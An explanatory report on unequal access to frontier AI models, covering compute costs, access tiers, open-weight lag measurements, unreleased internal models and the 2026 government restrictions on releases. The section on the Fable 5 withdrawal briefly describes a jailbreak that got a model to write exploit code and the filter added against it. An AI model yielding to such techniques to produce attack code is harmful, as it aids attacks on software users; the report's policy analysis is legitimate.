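# Unequal access to frontier AI: effects on democracy, competition and public testing

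## What access to a frontier AI model consists of

Unequal access to frontier AI means that some people and organisations can use the strongest AI systems earlier, more heavily or on better terms than everyone else. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given time. That level keeps rising, so a model that counted as frontier in spring may no longer count by winter. A few companies build these models and largely decide who gets them. Some models reach the public months after the first users get them, and some never do. Companies often have a serious reason to hold a model back, since criminals or hostile states could misuse it, but doing so also leaves a few people with tools that others lack.

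### Models, weights and cost

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the software that uses them to turn an input (a question, a contract, a page of code) into an output. During training, the developer runs the model over huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is every later use of the finished model. Both need computing capacity, or compute, which means specialised chips in data centres. The developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it, while every request adds to the cost of inference.

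The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and artificial training data. Final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, about 23% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12% of $216 million at Z.ai. This matters for access because latecomers who can learn from the leaders, for instance by training on the outputs of their models, might skip much of the exploration. If so, they should put a larger share of their money into final runs. Of the two Chinese developers, only MiniMax fits that prediction, and three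 companies are too few to settle the question.

Spending has since grown sharply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Inference, the computing used to serve customers, is a large part of the total. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 compute bill was $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. Developers must also commit money long before they earn it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

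Few organisations can afford these costs. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a self-reinforcing loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more data centres. Universities now produce almost no notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on a hand-picked list rather than a census, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies and one to academia.

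But chips alone do not explain the concentration. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five largest frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million. So most AI compute probably goes to uses other than these developers' work, as Epoch AI also concludes. Research staff are the other large expense. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware 47–67%.

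### The levels of access

The table lists the levels of access to these models in their usual order, though companies differ and the upper levels overlap. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

| Who | What they usually get | What they can do that the next group cannot |
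|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Internal models, which the developer uses in-house and has not released, along with weights and training code | Inspect and change the model at will |
| Government bodies | Some models before release, for safety tests or state work | In some cases, use a version that refuses fewer requests |
| Selected partners | Some unreleased models, through a service that the developer controls | Use the newest model months early, or use one that never goes on sale |
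| Paying businesses | Released models through an API | Buy as much use as they can pay for, build products on the model, sometimes fine-tune it |
| Subscribers | Released models in an app, up to a usage limit | Use larger models, and use them more |
| Free users | Usually a smaller model, with tight limits | Use a model without owning or renting any hardware |
| People who download open weights | A model whose weights anyone can download and run, usually some way behind the frontier | Alter the model freely and keep it for good |

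The lower boundaries shift with supply. Earlier in 2026, according to FreeAcademy's *Claude Pro vs Max vs Free (2026)* (2026), Anthropic's free users got a mid-sized model, while a Pro subscription at about $20 a month gave access to all of the company's public models. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that on 20 July Pro subscribers effectively lost Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public. Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, kept it and could still spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it. But Anthropic cut the weekly limit by a third the same day, so the amount of Fable 5 that a Max subscription bought also fell by about a third.

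Pro subscribers received a single $100 credit and then paid the same price as businesses. Noqta (2026) gives that price as $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. At those rates, a long programming session that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30, more than a month of Pro. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan* applies the same rule to the later Fable 5.2.

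Anthropic said it made this change because it lacked capacity. That is plausible, since Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found the whole industry short of compute even with the largest cloud companies on course to invest nearly $700 billion in a year. The shortage favours customers who can pay by the token. Tully reports that 11,900 organisations were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Safety had little to do with this change, but fear of misuse plays a much larger part higher up the table, where partners get models that nobody else can buy.

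Downloaders come last in this order because their models usually trail the best ones and they must find their own hardware, but the order doesn't account for how much control they have. Unlike even the largest business customer, they have the weights on their own machines, so they can fine-tune without permission, remove refusals and keep their data private, and nobody can switch the model off. "More access" can therefore mean a stronger model or more control over a weaker one, and a person may have good reason to want the second.

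### Structured access

Everyone in the table between the developer's staff and the people who download the model normally uses it remotely. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for this arrangement, in which people use a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights. It divides the controls into two sets. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Some are built into the model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests. Others are procedures the developer follows, such as vetting customers, sorting them into tiers, setting quotas, watching for abuse and cutting off offenders. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from changing or copying the model to get round the use controls. Fine-tuning can still fit this scheme if the developer vets each change and makes it on its own machines.

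Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Information is hard to release in part. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the code that produces text. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the whole working model, and the rest could not use it. The provider of a hosted service can allow one use and block another, and can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, but published weights cannot be recalled. Giving weights only to selected people seems not much safer. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others whom it approved one by one, and that the weights had leaked a week later.

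One obvious objection to structured access is that it leaves the decision to the developer, who is also selling the product. Shevlane grants this, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law bans shops from selling alcohol to minors. He also argues that free distribution would not share out this power, because each user could do as they like with their own copy but would have no say over what others do with theirs. He adds that new tools often strengthen people who already have power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but it is the police who may lawfully use them to make arrests, and an employee cannot put the boss under AI surveillance.

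The first reply holds only where someone has written such rules. The second shows that wide access does not guarantee equality, but it leaves open whether narrow access makes inequality worse. A group with money and legal authority could gain even more from a tool if nobody else had it.

A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, takes the opposite side. It notes that AI research developed through open publication, and argues that the later shift to closed systems is itself a risk because it centralises control. It also argues that open models let small firms, schools and libraries adapt a system for far less than it costs to build one. But the essay acknowledges that creating new models is prohibitively expensive. Open access therefore depends on wealthy developers continuing to give away their models' weights.

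### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Some of this dispute comes from the word "democratising", which both camps use and AI companies often put in their mission statements. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word.

The most common kind of AI democratisation is the democratisation of use, which means that more people can use AI tools because they are cheap, simple or free. Democratising development means that more people can help to build and adapt the models. One example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than a thousand volunteers around the world built it over a year with money from the French government. Democratising profits means spreading the money, through taxes or something like the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a company binds itself to donate part of its profits if they ever exceed a set share of the world's economic output,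 such as 1%. Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over who may build, use and share it. They could have that influence through their legislatures or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

These four can conflict. Few people need a model that designs drugs, and the same model could design poisons. A society might let only vetted laboratories use it, while making sure that everyone can get the medicines. If the public chose that arrangement, democratic governance would require restricting access. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, and hold that wider use, development or profit-sharing is good only to the extent that the people affected want it. Their argument is persuasive, but it doesn't justify a company restricting a model without asking anyone.

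OpenAI shows how far use and governance can come apart. Around a billion people use its products, by Epoch AI's figure. None of them, as a user, has a vote on which models OpenAI trains, which it releases or how much of its compute goes to serving them. (In 2025 about half did, and research and development took the rest.)

Even buying a share in an AI company may bring little influence. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for its stock-market listing, offers the public shares with one vote each. A company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. The trust exists to hold Anthropic to its public purpose and limits the founders' power, but two small groups still control the company, and Claude's users don't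 elect either of them.

### From unequal access to harm

Power concentration happens when a small group gains large and unchecked power over everyone else. A company that serves a billion people does not meet this definition as long as courts, voters, regulators or rivals can still stop it.

Marciniak argues that a private company's decisions begin to work like public rules, and the danger to people's rights is greatest, when four conditions coincide: the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. The Pro subscribers who lost Fable 5 could spend their $20 with another company, but a researcher who wants to test a model that only its developer and a few partners can use has no alternative.

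Unequal access could harm competition, democratic participation and public testing, but each harm depends on further steps that would have to be shown. For competition to suffer, a firm with an early or exclusive model has to turn it into lower costs or better products, and its rivals have to fail to catch up before the advantage becomes lasting. In politics, a campaign or lobby with the stronger model has to win over more voters or officials than it would have with an ordinary one, or citizens with weaker tools have to end up worse informed. Public testing suffers if outsiders miss faults because they lack access, and not just because they lack time or money. In the most extreme case, a group with sole use of such systems could escape every check on its power.

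Each of these causal chains can fail if the gap between models closes within weeks or the cheaper model does the job equally well. Access can also appear to have an effect when it has none, because the firms, campaigns and laboratories that get the best models tend to be rich and well staffed already and would probably have done well without them. The best evidence comes from comparing similar people on the same task, some with the stronger model and some without it.

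## How far public models trail the strongest ones

An ordinary user can fall behind the strongest AI in three ways. Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best closed model that people can pay for may still be weaker than what its developer runs internally. And two people with the same model can get very different work out of it if one can afford a thousand times more use.

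Researchers often measure how far open-weight models lag, and their estimates range from about two to ten months. Nobody has published a measurement of the gap between internal and public models, so the evidence for it is mathematical results and the accounts of anonymous employees. The evidence for the gap in budgets is price lists and a few known bills.

### Open-weight and closed models

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by counting the time since a closed model first reached the same test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for 3 December 2026, using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.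 The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Any single figure therefore depends on how recently a model came out, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle". The lags at release don't follow a clear trend either. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin projected that a shrinking lag on one index would reach zero on that date, but doubted the forecast because the lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

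Most other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI, which has its own index, found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cybersecurity alone, it found a lag of six to seven months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

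The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The testers also ran the models on simulated company networks. On one that required a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs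 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported in December 2026 that the gap was broadly unchanged.

Open-weight models may not be especially weak at cybersecurity. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that on cybersecurity it matched a closed model from February, but overall it matched only one from December 2025. Its lag was therefore longer overall than on cybersecurity, the reverse of what Epoch AI found.

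The size of the gap may depend more on the choice of test than on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train models to do well on public questions, either deliberately or by accidentally including them in the training data. A gap of three months is therefore near the low end. People may notice no more than that on familiar work, but half a year seems a safer assumption for long or unusual tasks.

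### From months to capability

A lag in months says little until one knows how fast the frontier moves:

capability gap = lag in time × rate of progress

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lag is a gap of about 3.5 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would be a gap of 7 points. Open-weight models could therefore fall further behind in capability even if the lag stayed at three months.

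Frontier scores rise in jumps as new models come out, but the formula assumes they rise smoothly. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier, so the formula gives a gap of 5.9 points. The actual gap to the best closed model was about 7.5 points, partly because Gemini 3 Pro had scored two points above that level. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost 11 points, though the lag had grown by only three days. Such jumps help to explain why Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points for a four-month lag, where the formula gives 4.7.

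Small errors in a score can also produce large errors in the estimated lag. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K2.6's score is 149.4 to 152.6, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. If Kimi's true score is just below 150, it was more than eight months behind rather than five.

Epoch AI's index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard if capable models do badly on it. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between two models has any meaning. A score of 165 is therefore not 10% better than 150. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as new results come in, which can change old scores. In October 2025 it put the average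 open-closed gap at 7 points and compared it to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 tables those two models are only 3 points apart, so the old 7-point gap and the newer 8-point gap are in different units.

A gap of a few points on the index can still reflect a real difference in capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 99% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169, is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, at 166. But the index doesn't show whether those 3 points matter for a particular job. Some jobs need the newest model, while an older one is already good enough for others. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model was reliably good enough, and the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks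 that suited the best closed models. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, which is half a year behind on cybersecurity, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Task length is a more concrete measure than index points. Mozilla uses data from METR, a group that tests AI models, on the length of tasks (in hours of skilled human work) that a model can complete half the time. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. At any given time, the best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the doubling time were half as long, the same lag would make the ratio about 3. Mozilla adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of less than eight hours, so the gap affects people with longer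 ones.

The rate of progress is becoming harder to estimate. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend, which might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests that public models' research skills are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

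### Internal and public models

Raschka's 93 days is the lag behind the best closed model that people can buy, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The full lag behind the strongest models also includes any lead that internal models have over public ones. If that lead were three months, to pick a number for illustration, a Kimi user would be about six months behind.

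The most direct testimony comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen unnamed sources who know the debates inside the two companies told Mills that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. The number of sources lends the claim weight, and the companies' replies in the report do not dispute it. But the sources give no scores or dates. Some insiders also want the companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful the present ones are.

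Mathematics is better evidence, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions on which much of the theory of algorithms had rested. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the assumption was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The new method brings it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, since even for a list of a billion numbers, the smaller 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps.

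A month later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

These proofs show the minimum that the internal models can do, but not how far the public models trail them. Measuring that gap would take a trial in which a public model got the same problem, the same computing budget and the same expert help. "Unreleased" also covers both models that will never go on sale and models that are days from launch. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October, so for 13 days it was unreleased too. The model behind the October proof may be far ahead of Fable 5.2 or closely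 related to it.

### What different budgets buy

In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not on general sale, worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, which effectively halves the strength of its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage.

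*The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a smaller Anthropic research run with what subscribers get. The comparison counts only the tokens a model writes, priced at $40 per million, the rate for the top public models in November. The figure for the $200 plan is an outside estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Budget | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Free plan | Usually a smaller model, with tight limits |
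| $20 a month | With Claude, no regular allowance for the top model; a further $20 buys 500,000 tokens of it |
| $200 a month | At most about 60 million tokens a month, worth some $2,500 |
| The research run in Parekh's comparison | 31 million tokens in 36 hours, worth about $1,250 |
| The HAWK attack | 60 hours of work by Mythos Preview, for about $100,000 |

A subscriber who used every token of a $200 plan would need 40 months to consume as much as the HAWK attack did. In the attack's 60 hours, that subscriber could use only about $210 worth of tokens, almost 500 times less. A student or small charity limited to such a plan could not do research on that scale. A business can pay by the token, though, and $1,250 for a day and a half of research is less than many firms pay a consultant. But such a firm still could not have bought access to the model in Parekh's comparison, which was also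 unreleased.

Falling prices are closing part of this gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Open-weight models help. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model made less progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. But cheaper tokens also let the richest users run more of them, so the difference in what people can attempt today can stay large even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply.

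### What widens and narrows the gaps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow unless somebody intervenes. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) reasons, as in the formula above, that the same delay produces a larger gap when progress speeds up. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen, because developers will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing a model.

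Before a release, a developer has to build filters against misuse, design the product, secure its cloud partners' systems and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that don't help with AI research, such as making slides. All this takes people and computing away from building the next model. Patel also expects AI to start doing whole white-collar jobs within a year or two. Each release could then bring public anger or government action, which a developer might avoid by keeping the model in-house. The benefit of releasing also shrinks, because a company that expects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would earn much more by getting there first than by selling a little more of what it has now. If both the lag and the rate of progress doubled, the gap between public models and the strongest ones would quadruple, from 3.5 points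 to 14, assuming an initial lag of three months.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's supporting figures, which come from a leaked investor letter. According to the letter's estimates, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of the company's compute goes to training, experiments and that internal use. The 70% figure is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that research and training made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, not counting internal use of finished models. But the letter's figures are an investor's estimates, and heavy internal use doesn't by itself show that the models used internally are much better than the public ones.

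The main objection to Patel's forecast is financial. Anthropic needs customers or investors to pay for the infrastructure it has already committed to, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real revenue brings in further investment. A company that stopped releasing good models would also lose business to any rival that kept releasing them. In October, the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 3 points of each other on Epoch AI's index. This pressure is strong now, but it would weaken if all the leading companies held back together, or if they found a way to earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people favour something close to the second arrangement, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get only products for fields such as science and business.

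Scarce compute, safety work and government limits on release all tend to lengthen delays. Serving a large model to millions of people uses chips that its developer could use for research. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had put off the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. If a company finishes a model and then spends three months making it safe to sell, its own staff can use it in the meantime, which widens the gap. If it delays training instead, its staff have to wait as well, so the gap need not grow.

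Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps open-weight developers catch up. They can't do this with a model whose outputs they can't get, so longer delays before release could slow open-weight models as well. Wide release can also help the developer that sells the model. Interconnects suggests that closed companies may be able to train their models directly on user feedback, which open-weight developers cannot easily do because they don't see how others use their models. That would give closed companies a reason to keep releasing strong models, and would make those models harder for open-weight developers to match.

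## How companies and governments decide who gets a model

Between April and July 2026, several leading AI models went to a short list of users while everyone else waited. Anthropic drew up the first list alone, but by the end of June the US government had a say in who got access. Nobody published criteria precise enough for an outsider to predict who would be chosen.

| Restriction | Who chose | Published criteria | Who went without | Appeal | How it ended |
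|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Anthropic | Broad: makers and operators of critical software | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, later 200 | None announced | Public version with limits on hacking, 9 June; fuller access by application, 6 October |
| Fable 5, from 12 June | Commerce Department | None | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Licence application or lawsuit | Back worldwide on 1 July |
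| Mythos 5, from 12 June | Commerce Department | "Trusted partners" | At first everyone, then mainly foreign partners | Licence application or lawsuit | In stages from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI and the administration | None | Everyone outside a small group | None announced | Public release on 9 July |

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that could use the model for defence, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. All eleven are American, and only one, JPMorganChase, is a bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would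 pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, two and a half times the price later set for Fable 5.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. Free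 Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* mentions a few undisclosed Indian organisations.

Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect favours large institutions. Fifth Third, the ninth-largest US bank, got in. Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third's invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank's role* reports that the bank's chief financial officer attributed this to the payments it handles for government programmes, US Customs and employers. A community bank with 20,000 customers would be unlikely to qualify, however weak its defences. Independent researchers also had little chance, though Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to add next. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others lobbied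 Anthropic for two months. OpenAI similarly vetted security researchers and firms before giving them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that pass risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. For most other work, the partners' lead over the public therefore ended after nine weeks. It lasted longer in security because Anthropic set the filters to also block some legitimate work.

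### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on government vetting on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

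The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". That could help some of the institutions left out of Glasswing. But the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital that officials leave out cannot use it to demand access.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

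Ten days after the order, the government moved to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on 11 June about a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said they then gave the company 90 minutes to do so.

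That evening a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and that every model Anthropic later tested could do the same, including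 its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with it.

Officials disagreed. One said only Mythos had reached the level that worried them. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. The government also had to act before anyone had fully studied the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities, even a few days' delay could have been harmful.

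The legal basis for the letter was weak. Export controls usually cover goods and technology that leave the country, but a Fable user receives the model's answers, not its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter also applied to foreigners everywhere, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

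Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to Fable might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could distil the model. It compares distillation to turning compiled software back into source code, which engineers can do laboriously. The export rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of distillation alone seems a poor reason to treat access to a model as one.

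Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but negotiation between the company and the government, rather than the lawsuit, restored access. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

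By then Anthropic had added a filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer than American ones for Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

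### GPT-5.6 and the July report

At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI said it had agreed voluntarily, but it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models offline.

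In OpenAI's own tests, Sol fell below the company's most serious category of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The restriction lasted 13 days. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports the general release on 9 July.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), published by CNBC a week later, relies on two unnamed people. One said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. The report also says that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the administration had presented as a way to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of choosing who gets new models. A White House official denied that the government approves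 releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is consistent with the text of the June order, which makes cooperation voluntary and limits the clearinghouse to software flaws. But it is hard to reconcile with what had happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 a few weeks earlier. Companies that have seen the government shut down a competitor's model may treat its requests as mandatory, even if the law does not require them to comply. That does not prove that every later release needed approval, which is what one of CNBC's sources had predicted.

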